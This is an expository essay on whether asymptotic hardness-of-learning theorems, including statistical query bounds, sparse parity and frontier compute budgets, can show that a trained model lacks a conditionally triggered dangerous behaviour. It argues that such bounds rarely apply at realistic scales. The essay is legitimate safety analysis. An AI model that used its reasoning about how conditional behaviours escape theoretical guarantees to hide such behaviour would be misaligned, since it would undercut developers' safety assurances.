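# Asymptotic hardness-of-learning results and the finite scale of frontier AI training

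## What a hardness bound says and what a training run spends

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many examples and computational steps it takes to learn a rule. Some of its theorems show that a certain algorithm will find the rule given enough of both, and specify how much is enough. Hardness results, or lower bounds, show that no algorithm of a certain type can learn every rule in some class without using at least a certain number of examples or steps. Most of these results are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the requirement grows as the problem gets larger without limit, but don't give the requirement at any particular size.

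A large language model, on the other hand, comes out of a training run of one particular size. A developer picks a neural network, feeds it some trillions of words and word fragments, adjusts its weights a few hundred thousand times by gradient descent (nudging every weight in the direction that lowers the error), and stops. Whether a theorem about unlimited growth constrains such a run matters for AI safety because of an argument that goes roughly like this:

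1. To behave dangerously in some particular way, a model has to compute some function of its input. A model that misbehaves only under a certain condition, for instance, has to compute whether the condition holds.
2. Functions of that kind are hard to learn from examples: the cost grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.
3. So gradient descent has not produced a network that computes the function, and the model does not have the behaviour.

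The hardness premise describes how the computation needed to learn a function grows with its size $n$, but a training run uses a fixed amount of computation on a function of a particular size. If the computation needed grows like $2^n$, it is about a thousand operations at $n = 10$ and infeasible for anyone at $n = 300$. The conclusion that a model has not learned a function therefore requires a further premise, that learning this function at its actual size takes more computation than the developer used. The theorem alone cannot establish that premise.

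### What the notation leaves out

Theorists state growth rates in a notation that deliberately omits constant factors and behavior at small sizes. Let $n$ be the *size parameter*, such as the number of input bits or the number of input bits that affect the answer, and let $f(n)$ be the amount of a resource, such as computing time, needed at size $n$. "$f(n)$ is $O(g(n))$" means that there are constants $C$ and $n_0$ such that $f(n) \le C \cdot g(n)$ for every $n \ge n_0$. "$f(n)$ is $\Omega(g(n))$" is the matching lower bound, meaning that $f(n) \ge c \cdot g(n)$ for some positive constant $c$ and all sufficiently large $n$. Growth is *superpolynomial* if it eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$, even $n^{1000}$. Both $2^n$ and the much slower-growing $n^{\log n}$ are superpolynomial.

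These definitions don't require anyone to work out $c$, $C$ or $n_0$. A function equal to $2^n$ divided by a trillion is still $\Omega(2^n)$, and so is one that stays at zero up to $n = 10{,}000$ and equals $2^n$ after that. The notation also drops lower-order terms, so $n^3 + 10^6 n^2$ is $O(n^3)$, even though the $10^6 n^2$ term is larger for every $n$ below a million. Omitting these details is reasonable because the constants depend on the machine and on how carefully the proof was done, while the growth rate mostly doesn't. But a reader who wants to know about a particular training run needs the constants and lower-order terms.

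Omitting the constant matters most when it is in an exponent. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that tries to match the outputs of a network with $n$ inputs and a single layer of $m$ hidden units. The paper proves that a broad family of algorithms needs at least $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ queries to the data, unless the answers are extremely precise. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and logarithms to base 2, the bound is about $10^{30}$ queries if the constant inside the $\Omega$ is 1, and about 1,000 if it is 0.1. The summary of the theorem in the paper's introduction is compatible with both values.

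### Hard in what sense

Hardness results also differ in which resource they bound. A *sample bound* gives a minimum number of examples. With fewer, no learner can identify the rule, even with unlimited computing power, because several candidates still fit the data. A *computation bound* gives a minimum number of operations, and it can hold even when data are plentiful. Suppose the rule is one of $2^{100}$ candidates, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Each random example then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so a few hundred examples will almost certainly leave only the right one. Finding it by checking candidates one at a time could still take $2^{100}$ checks. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so the safety argument relies mostly on computation bounds.

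A worst-case bound guarantees only that each algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class. An average-case bound is stronger because it covers a problem drawn at random from a stated distribution. Goel and colleagues mention an older hardness result for neural networks in which the training set consists of encrypted messages from a public-key cryptosystem, so learning the labels amounts to breaking the encryption. They object that such data are unrealistic, and their own theorem uses much simpler data, with inputs drawn from a bell curve and noise-free labels. But the *target*, the rule that produced the labels, is still specially built. They construct a family of networks whose outputs are uncorrelated with each other and prove that this family is hard to learn. Since the class of all one-layer networks contains this family, they conclude that the whole class is hard too.

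The hardness of part of a class does imply the hardness of the whole class, but the safety argument needs to infer the hardness of one member from that of the whole class, which is invalid. Goel and colleagues cite work in which gradient descent does learn one-layer networks if the weight vectors of the hidden units are close enough to orthogonal, or the output weights are all positive, or both. If the function behind a dangerous behaviour is one of these learnable cases, the hardness of the class offers no protection.

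Hardness bounds also differ in which algorithms they cover. Nobody knows how to prove that a learning problem of this sort is hard for every efficient algorithm. Such a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. Theorists can instead prove a bound outright for a limited class of algorithms, though an algorithm outside that class may do better than the bound. They can also cover all efficient algorithms by assuming that some encryption scheme is secure, but the bound may fail if the scheme is not secure.

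### Learning from averages

The limited class that matters most for neural networks is the *statistical query (SQ) model*, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy data. An SQ algorithm never receives an individual example. It submits a function $q(x, y)$ of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance $\tau$, and gets back some number $r$ with

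$$|r - \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)]| \le \tau,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole data distribution. Any number inside that band is a legal answer, including the least helpful one. Suppose a query averages 0.0004 under one candidate rule and −0.0004 under another. With a tolerance of 0.001 the reply can be 0 in both cases, and the query has done nothing to tell the candidates apart.

Answering a query more precisely takes more data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states that an average over $O(\tau^{-2}\log(1/\delta))$ examples answers one query to within $\tau$, with a chance $\delta$ of failure. A tolerance of one in a thousand takes on the order of a million examples, and every further factor of ten in precision takes a hundred times as many. This is why SQ lower bounds account for tolerance as well as the number of queries.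 For parity functions (the XOR of an unknown set of input bits), an SQ algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or use an exponentially small tolerance.

Gradient descent fits the model because a gradient is an average over data. Let $h_\theta$ be the *learner*, the network in training, with parameters $\theta$. If the loss is the squared error, the entry of its gradient for a single parameter $\theta_j$ is

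$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - h_\theta(x))^2\big] = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\,\frac{\partial h_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\Big].$$

The labels $y$ appear only in the last term, so training learns about the target only through correlations between the label and functions of the input, one for each parameter. A gradient step on a network with $p$ parameters therefore amounts to $p$ statistical queries. This also holds for full-batch gradient descent, which averages over the entire training set at every step, as long as the set is large enough for its averages to fall within tolerance of the true ones. What the optimizer does with the averages afterwards, such as applying momentum or rescaling, makes no difference because it adds no new information about the target. Changing the learner's size or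 design doesn't help either. Goel and colleagues stress that, for any learner of polynomial size, their bound depends only on the training algorithm.

Adding noise makes the fit tighter. Zhao adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every gradient descent update. If two versions of an update differ by much less than $s$, the noise makes them nearly indistinguishable, so approximate averages work as well as exact ones. For a run of $T$ steps on $p$ parameters, an SQ algorithm with tolerance of about $\delta s / (T\sqrt{p})$ can reproduce the whole training run with failure probability at most $\delta$. A lower bound that holds at that tolerance therefore also applies to the noisy training.

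Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, as Goel and colleagues point out, is not strictly speaking a statistical query (SQ) algorithm. SGD estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, or in the extreme case from just one, so the estimate depends on individual examples in ways that a true average would not. Goel and colleagues cite a result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, given a suitable network and suitable starting weights, which Abbe and Sandon construct for the purpose.

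Frontier developers don't deliberately do anything like Abbe and Sandon's construction. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), gives a maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens for the larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run with batches this large probably has far more in common with noisy gradient descent on averages than with that construction, though no theorem backs this judgment. Zhao is similarly cautious, and treats the SQ bounds as real obstacles for methods that make progress through robust averages, not as limits on everything a training procedure could do with raw examples. The SQ model also assumes a single fixed source of data. Pre-training on a collected text corpus comes close to meeting this assumption, but the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-AI applies afterwards doesn't, because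 the model's own outputs become training material and change as the model changes.

### How much success the bound excludes

A theorem that a function is hard to learn must define what counts as learning it. *Weak learning* means doing detectably better than chance. With two equally likely labels, guessing is wrong half the time, and a weak learner is wrong slightly less often. *Low-error learning* means getting nearly all the answers right.

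Goel and colleagues make the difference exact. With labels of +1 and −1, let $c(x)$ be the average label at input $x$, and let $f$ be the learner's guess. The error rate is then

$$\Pr[f(x) \ne y] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[c(x) f(x)].$$

The expectation on the right is the learner's *advantage*. An advantage of 0.02 means an error rate of 49 percent, which is useless for most purposes but still counts as weak learning if the learner can achieve it reliably. Low error implies an advantage (unless the target is so close to zero everywhere that there is hardly anything to predict), so a theorem that rules out weak learning also rules out low error. A theorem that rules out only low error, however, is consistent with a weak learner that gets 80 percent of the answers right.

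Which kind of hardness theorem the safety argument needs depends on the behaviour. A model that misjudges a condition four times in ten may still do damage the other six times, and then only a theorem showing that even weak learning is hard would be reassuring. Other behaviours might need near-perfect computation, and a theorem showing that low error is hard to achieve could be enough. If a condition holds on only one input in a million, a network that never reacts to it has an error rate of one in a million. That is very low by the usual standard, but it doesn't show that the network computes the condition. Anyone applying a hardness theorem to a dangerous behaviour therefore has to check that "learning", as the theorem defines it, matches what the model must do to have the behaviour.

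### The size of a frontier run

A handful of quantities describe what a run spends. *Parameters* are the adjustable weights of the network. *Tokens* are the words and word fragments of the training text, and the *context length* is how many of them the model can take in at once. Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A standard rule of thumb puts the total at

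$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, plus about twice as much work to compute the gradient. Many current models are *mixtures of experts*, which route each token through a small part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. The formula ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, so it underestimates the compute needed to train on very long texts.

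According to its developer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 33 trillion tokens, and accepts a context of one million tokens. By the formula, its training took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Dividing the training tokens by the maximum batch size gives at least 350,000 updates. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion tokens, from which the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Open models have kept growing since. In 2026, Kimi presented K2's successor, K3, as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

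The leading closed models took more compute to train, and their developers mostly don't publish how much. The best public source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of training runs. It estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That estimate is somewhat dated, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quoted it in September 2025, and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

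The only figures for the training compute of 2026 models are informal guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates about $10^{27}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate assumes that 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which together perform about $4 \times 10^{20}$ low-precision operations per second, ran for three months at 40 percent utilization. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives a probable figure of $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for Mythos 5.

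Powers of two make these numbers easier to set against a bound, since so many bounds are exponentials.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Basis for the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | $2^{40}$ | $2^{44}$ | $2^{81}$ | formula, from developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2^{41}$ | $2^{45}$ | $2^{83}$ | formula, from developer's figures |
| Grok 4 | – | – | $2^{89}$ | Epoch AI's estimate |
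| Mythos 5 | – | – | $2^{90}$ | informal forum estimate |

The estimates are rough, but the errors are small on a scale of powers of two. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a table from mid-2025, gives a confidence level for each entry. GPT-4, at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is "low-precision" because Epoch AI had to work from the hardware and the length of the run. Where that information was missing, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about one unit in the exponent of two. The figures also omit some of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* defines training compute as the final run alone, excluding earlier experiments.

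In the terms of the SQ model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 350,000 updates, each with one query per parameter, come to about $2^{59}$ queries. An average over one full batch is accurate to roughly one part in ten thousand, or $2^{-13}$. Pooling all 33 trillion tokens for a single query would give about $2^{-22}$ if each token counted as an independent example, which is a generous assumption because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Zhao's theorem on noisy gradient descent requires far more precision. Leaving aside its unstated constant, and assuming a very large noise of standard deviation 1 in every parameter and a one percent chance of failure, it requires a tolerance near $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The theorem could carry a lower bound over to a run of this size only if the bound held even against answers that precise.

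### Where the curve crosses the budget

The *threshold size* of a bound is the value of the size parameter at which the cost first exceeds the training budget. Here it is for a budget of $2^{89}$ operations and several possible costs, on the assumption that each formula is exact and counts operations directly:

| Cost of learning | Threshold size |
|---|---|
| $2^n$ | 90 |
| $2^n$ divided by a million | 109 |
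| $2^{n/10}$ | about 890 |
| $n^{10}$ | about 480 |
| $n^{\log_2 n}$ | about 690 |
| $n^{0.1 \log_2 n}$ | about 960 million |

A constant in the exponent matters a great deal, but a constant in front of an exponential hardly matters, since dividing the required compute by a million allows only 19 more bits. The table includes $n^{10}$ because it is a polynomial, hence "easy" in the asymptotic sense, yet it exhausts the compute budget at a smaller size than the superpolynomial $n^{\log_2 n}$ does. The superpolynomial is the larger of the two only above $n = 1{,}024$.

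A context of a million tokens can hold inputs far larger than most of these thresholds. But the size parameter in many bounds is the number of input bits that affect the answer, and a function can depend on twelve bits out of a million. The safety argument therefore depends much more on the size of the function and the constants in the bound than on the exact compute budget. A hundredfold error in the compute estimate shifts the threshold for $2^n$ by six or seven bits. Changing the constant in the exponent of $n^{\log_2 n}$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the threshold by more than a million.

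## Sparse parity: a hard rule that small networks learn

The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the $(n,k)$ *sparse parity* problem, each input is a string of $n$ random bits, and its label is the parity of $k$ of them, the same $k$ every time. The learner has to find out which $k$ bits matter from labeled inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to a light bulb with $n$ switches. Flipping any of the $k$ working switches toggles the bulb, and the other switches do nothing.

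Here is an example with $n = 6$ and $k = 3$, where the relevant bits are the first, third and fourth:

| Input | Relevant bits | Label | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | – |
| 100101 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | third bit flipped |
| 111101 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | second bit flipped |

There are 20 ways to choose three bits out of six, so the learner has 20 candidate rules. With 50 bits and $k = 3$, there are 19,600. In general there are $\binom{n}{k}$ candidates, a number that grows like $n^k$ when $k$ stays fixed.

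### Why a near miss gives no hint

Suppose a learner in the six-bit example guesses bits 1, 3 and 5, two of which are right. Its prediction differs from the true label exactly when bits 4 and 5 differ, which happens half the time, so it is correct on 32 of the 64 possible inputs. A guess of bits 2, 5 and 6, all wrong, also scores 32. The score rises to 64 only when all three bits are right, so the learner can't use it to tell whether a wrong guess is partly right.

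Theorists usually write the bits as +1 and −1, which turns the parity of a set $S$ of bits into a product, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. For any two different sets $S$ and $S'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\big] = 0,$$

so different parities are completely uncorrelated, or *orthogonal*.

This makes parity hard for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which receive only averages over the data. The part of a query that depends on the label is a function with values between −1 and 1. Because parities are orthogonal, the squares of that function's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. So at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation above the tolerance $\tau$, and for all the others the learner may get back the same uninformative number. At a tolerance of 0.1, one query rules out at most 100 candidates. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues,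 2022) gives the resulting bound for $T$ queries as $T/\tau^2 \ge \Omega(n^k)$. At constant tolerance the learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries, so it can't do much better than trying every subset.

Far fewer examples are enough to determine the rule, so the difficulty is entirely computational. Roughly 15 examples can identify one rule among 19,600, and about $k \log n$ are enough in general.

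For a fixed $k$, $n^k$ is polynomial in $n$. The bound becomes superpolynomial only if $k$ grows with $n$, for instance if half of the bits are relevant. The claim that parity is hard is therefore about large $k$. At $n = 50$, $k = 3$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the counting argument above gives a lower bound of only 196 queries.

Parity without noise is easy for an algorithm that can look at individual examples. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can solve for the parity from about $n$ examples in about $n^3$ operations. This method fails if some of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that any algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps to learn noisy sparse parity.

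The SQ bound is also a worst-case bound over sets of bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it doesn't explain why any one fixed parity should be hard, since an algorithm could have that parity built in. This limitation matters less for sparse parity with ordinary networks, because the networks that Barak and colleagues study treat all input positions alike at the start of training, so every set of $k$ bits is equally hard for them.

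### What the small networks did

Barak and colleagues trained networks on fresh random examples at each step, for every combination of $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 and $k$ = 2, 3 or 4. They used 15 main architecture configurations. Some were ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units. Others were single neurons with a wavy or zigzag response, and one multiplied $k$ linear functions together. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights, and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024.

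A combination counted as a success if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100 percent accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Every combination succeeded. Three other configurations were more fragile and needed batches of at least 16. Two were networks with the minimum of $k$ hidden units, and the third was a small Transformer, the architecture behind language models.

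A side experiment tested a larger $k$. A four-layer network with hidden layers of 10, 10 and 1 units, about 430 parameters in total, learned the parity of 7 bits out of 30 within 500,000 steps when its layers were trained together. There are about two million possible rules of this kind. Each unit squares its input, so a single layer can't represent a parity of more than two bits, and training the layers one at a time gives no signal.

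To test whether the networks were just guessing until they got lucky, Barak and colleagues repeated training a million times and plotted how long each run took. Random guessing among the 19,600 candidates would produce more successes on the first try than on any later one, about 50 in a million runs. The actual runs had a long tail of slow successes, but none finished anywhere near the start. How long a run took depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which random examples it got.

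The networks were also not carrying out Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49 percent of the labels at random in a problem with $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, and a network with 100 hidden units still learned the rule. Flipping 49 percent of the labels shrinks every correlation with the label to a fiftieth of its size, so measuring one equally well takes about 2,500 times as many examples.

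### How gradient descent finds the bits

Gradient descent can make progress even though a nearly correct guess at the subset gives no hint of the right one. At the start of training, the network computes a function that correlates very slightly with a great many parities at once, rather than representing a single guess. Those correlations differ between relevant and irrelevant bits.

Barak and colleagues show this for a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let all its weights start at 1, and train it to correlate with the label. The gradient for weight $i$ is then

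$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi_S(x)\; x_i\; \mathbf{1}\big\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\big\}\Big].$$

The last factor is a majority vote, equal to 1 when at least half of the inputs are +1. The rest goes as follows:

1. If bit $i$ is relevant, then $\chi_S$ already contains $x_i$. Since $x_i^2 = 1$, the two cancel and leave a parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits.
2. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, multiplying by $x_i$ adds it to the product, which becomes a parity of $k+1$ bits.
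3. So each gradient entry measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with a parity of either $k-1$ or $k+1$ bits. These correlations are the *Fourier coefficients* of the majority function.
4. For even $k$ and large enough $n$, the coefficient for $k-1$ bits is the larger one, so the relevant weights get a larger push than the irrelevant ones.

Barak and colleagues call the difference a *Fourier gap*. For majority, it is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Detecting a gap of that size by averaging takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples.

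The Fourier coefficients of majority have an exact formula, so we can calculate the size of the gradient entries. With $n = 31$ and $k = 4$, the entries have a magnitude of about 0.0025 for the four relevant weights and about 0.0003 for the 27 irrelevant ones. Averaging over 100,000 examples leaves a random error about as large as the gap between these magnitudes, so the learner needs several hundred thousand examples to tell the two groups apart reliably. At $n = 61$, the gap is less than half as wide, and the learner needs about seven times as many examples.

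In practice, training updates the weights after every batch, without first collecting that many examples. The small, consistent push on the relevant weights adds up over the steps, while the random errors partly cancel. The loss hardly moves until the relevant weights have outgrown the irrelevant ones, and then the predictions improve abruptly.

Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and found steady progress during the flat stretch. For an idealized version of their product network, trained in continuous time with $k \ge 3$, they also prove that the error stays above 49 percent for nearly all the time before the network solves the problem. Wide networks with polynomial activations had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning. During a plateau, the loss curve can't show that a network isn't learning a rule, because a run that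 is about to succeed looks just like one that is making no progress.

The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. The main theorem for ordinary networks requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about $n^k$ examples, but in the experiments networks also learned from other starting weights and with batches of one. Barak and colleagues computed Fourier gaps numerically for some of these other cases and found them similar in size to the gap for majority, but they leave the proof open.

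### A bound that was never in the way

None of this contradicts the SQ bound. Edelman and colleagues give a version that makes the comparison easy. Take a network with $r$ parameters, trained for $T$ steps, with gradients accurate to within $\tau$ and a probability of success $\delta$. If

$$\frac{r\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k},$$

then for some parity the network's weights are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, still independent of the target after $T$ steps.

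The largest problem in the main experiments of Barak and colleagues had $n = 30$ and $k = 4$, which makes the right-hand side about 13,700. A network with 100 hidden units has 3,200 parameters here. Even if $\tau$ and $\delta$ are both 1, the values most favourable to the bound, the left-hand side exceeds the right at the fifth step. The theorem therefore rules out learning the rule only within the first four steps of this experiment, and Barak and colleagues allowed 100,000.

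Exceeding the bound doesn't guarantee learning. With $\tau = 1$, the errors could be as large as the gradients themselves, and no network would learn anything in five steps or in five million. The inequality only gives a point before which learning is impossible. But the safety argument needs learning to be impossible, and someone who reasoned from "parity is hard for gradient descent" to "this network of 3,200 parameters has not learned a parity" would have been wrong in every one of these settings.

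### The exponent that got worse

Barak and colleagues measured how training time grows on small problems, as one would need to do to extrapolate to larger ones without relying on the theorem. For a fixed $k$ and small $n$, the number of steps followed a power law, $t \propto n^\alpha$, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. They used a finer grid than in their main experiments, covering every $n$ from 10 to 40 and $k$ from 2 to 8 with a thousand runs per point, and they tested some networks at larger $n$.

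At larger $n$ the line bent upwards, meaning that the exponent had increased, so extrapolating from the small problems would have underestimated the number of steps. For example, if steps grow like $n^3$ up to $n = 30$, extrapolating to $n = 300$ predicts a thousandfold increase. If the exponent is 4 from there on, the actual increase is ten thousandfold, and the data up to $n = 30$ would show no sign of the change.

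Barak and colleagues suggest that drifting weights may be the cause. The Fourier gap is a property of the starting weights, so the ideal procedure would hold them fixed until there was enough data to see which gradient entries are larger, and then update them. Ordinary training updates the weights at every step, which may spoil the signal. There is some evidence against this hypothesis. For a neuron with a sinusoidal response, they found that the gap grew during training.

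The worse exponent means that larger problems are harder than the small ones suggest, but it is not reliable support for the safety argument, because it describes one training procedure with a constant learning rate. Other procedures use the same resources differently. Barak and colleagues note that with batches of about $n^k$ examples, the correct bits show up after a single step. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result that a variant of gradient descent using only the sign of each gradient entry learns a $k$-bit parity in a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, with batches of roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples.

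### Paying with data, width or luck

The inequality from Edelman and colleagues has four quantities on its left-hand side, and a learner can in principle escape the bound by changing any of them: it can use a bigger network, train for longer, average over more data to get more accurate gradients, or accept a small chance of success. Their paper studies how far one of these can replace another when the network trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples.

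Their main technique is to start each hidden neuron with connections to only $s$ of the $n$ inputs. Most such neurons miss some of the $k$ relevant bits. But a neuron that covers all of them has to pick them out of $s$ inputs instead of $n$, so it needs about $s^{k-1}$ examples instead of $n^{k-1}$. With $n = 100$, $k = 4$ and $s = 20$, about one neuron in 800 covers the four relevant bits, and it needs about 125 times fewer examples. A network with several thousand neurons will almost certainly contain a few such neurons. Edelman and colleagues prove that greater width can substitute for data in this way.

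Edelman and colleagues then trained about 200,000 networks with $n$ from 50 to 300, $k$ of 3 or 4, between 10 and 100,000 hidden neurons, and between 100 and a million examples. A run succeeded if its test error fell to 10 percent or less within 100,000 steps. Wide networks learned from far fewer than $n^k$ examples, and making a network wider essentially never hurt. Starting each neuron with just two connections helped further, and it let some networks succeed at the larger values of $n$, where the usual starting weights no longer worked. More data sometimes hurt. At certain widths, the networks succeeded with a small dataset, failed with a larger one, and succeeded again with a much larger one, which the paper doesn't explain. The runs took 600 hours of GPU time in total, or about ten seconds each.

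To test the lottery picture, they trained a network of 100 neurons on a problem with $n = 50$ and $k = 5$, kept the five neurons that had the largest weights after training, and reset those weights to their starting values. These five neurons learned quickly when retrained by themselves, but most sets of five neurons with new random starting weights did not.

This seems to clash with the earlier finding that no run got lucky. Barak and colleagues had also tested width, with up to three million hidden neurons on problems with $k = 3$, and found that beyond some point extra neurons didn't shorten training. If extra width gives a network more lottery tickets, training should have kept getting shorter.

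The two papers measure different kinds of luck, however. The million trials tested whether a run could find the answer by chance almost at once, whereas a winning neuron in the later paper starts from weights that make the signal easier to detect and still has to be trained. Barak and colleagues also gave their networks an endless supply of fresh examples, so a neuron that needs fewer of them has less of an advantage. And with the usual starting weights, every neuron connects to all $n$ inputs, so the neurons face gaps of broadly similar size and a winner isn't much better than the rest. Even in that setting, wide networks had fewer of the very slow runs. Edelman and colleagues found that width gave larger reductions in training time, but with limited data, where narrow networks barely succeeded or failed outright.

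Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, make the exchange between width and data more exact. They count *effective width*, which is roughly the number of really different functions that the hidden neurons compute. A thousand neurons that all do nearly the same thing have an effective width close to 1. For an idealized learner that starts with non-negative weights and can't change its first layer until it detects a signal, they find that the effective width $R$ and the number of fresh examples $N$ must satisfy

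$$N \times R \approx n^{k-1},$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$. With $n = 100$ and $k = 4$ the product is a million. Leaving the constants aside, a learner with a million examples could manage with a handful of different neurons, and one with 10,000 examples would need about a hundred. Once the relevant bits are known, about $k$ neurons are enough to compute the parity, whatever $n$ is. The size of a network that can hold a rule is therefore a poor guide to the size of a network that can discover it.

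### Newer experiments

Recent work has tried somewhat larger problems, mostly to test other ideas. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a faster training method on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. The 4-bit problem has about 230,000 candidate subsets, compared with 27,405 for the largest problem in the main grid of Barak and colleagues. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), a network learns a parity of 5 bits out of 50, which has about 2.1 million candidate subsets. That problem is made easier because each training example differs only slightly from the one before.

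*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) makes half of the bits relevant, so the difficulty of learning grows superpolynomially with the number of bits. There are 252 possible sets of relevant bits at 10 bits, about 185,000 at 20 and about 155 million at 30. Paren trained Transformers and plain multilayer networks, and both did worse as the number of bits grew. The plain networks improved steadily with more data.

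The Transformers behaved less predictably. With a fixed number of steps, giving them more distinct examples could lower their final accuracy. In one comparison, Paren doubled the network's width, doubled the number of steps and increased the dataset from 8,000 examples to 240,000, and the results got worse. Accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the larger runs weren't overfitting. They were learning more slowly, having seen each example about 21 times, compared with 320 times in the smaller runs. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the dataset, the effect weakened but did not disappear. Even with a budget above the lower bound, a network can fail to learn the rule if that budget is allocated badly.

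## Frontier budgets put into the parity bounds

In the small experiments, the statistical query (SQ) bound stopped mattering after a few training steps. One can also start from the budget of a frontier run and calculate how large a hidden parity would have to be before the run could not learn it. The two budgets used here are 2^45 tokens, about what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on, and 2^89 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

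The calculation assumes, as the theorems do, that the inputs are uniformly random bits, that the learner sees only averages, and that the target is the parity of a random set of those bits, unknown to the learner. In an *unrestricted parity*, that set can be any of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ input bits.

### How much of the gradient depends on the target

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) measures how much the gradient changes when the target changes. If the gradient is almost the same for every candidate target, following it can't lead to the right one.

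Let $h_\theta$ be the network in training, let $\chi_S$ be the target parity, and write $g_j(x)$ for the derivative of the network's output with respect to parameter $j$. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient entry for that parameter is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x)\,g_j(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)\big].$$

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Only the second term depends on the target, and it is the correlation between the target and $g_j$.
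2. Different parities are orthogonal. The squares of $g_j$'s correlations with all of them therefore add up to at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]$, just as the squared components of an arrow along perpendicular axes add up to at most its squared length.
3. With $N$ candidate parities, the average squared correlation is at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]/N$.
4. Adding up over all parameters, and writing $G^2$ for the sum of the $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]$, gives

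$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{N}.$$

For an unrestricted parity, $N = 2^n$, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most $G/2^{n/2}$. This is about $G/33{,}000$ at 30 bits and $G/10^{15}$ at 100 bits. A wider or deeper network may have a larger $G$, but its gradient noise grows with $G$. The bound has no hidden constant, so it is unusually easy to apply at a particular size.

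Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this on random parities, using a network with one hidden layer of $10n$ units. The network was large enough to represent any parity of its inputs, so any failure had to come from training. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance in what they considered a reasonable time. The small networks in the previous section could learn from 30-bit inputs because at most seven of the bits affected the answer.

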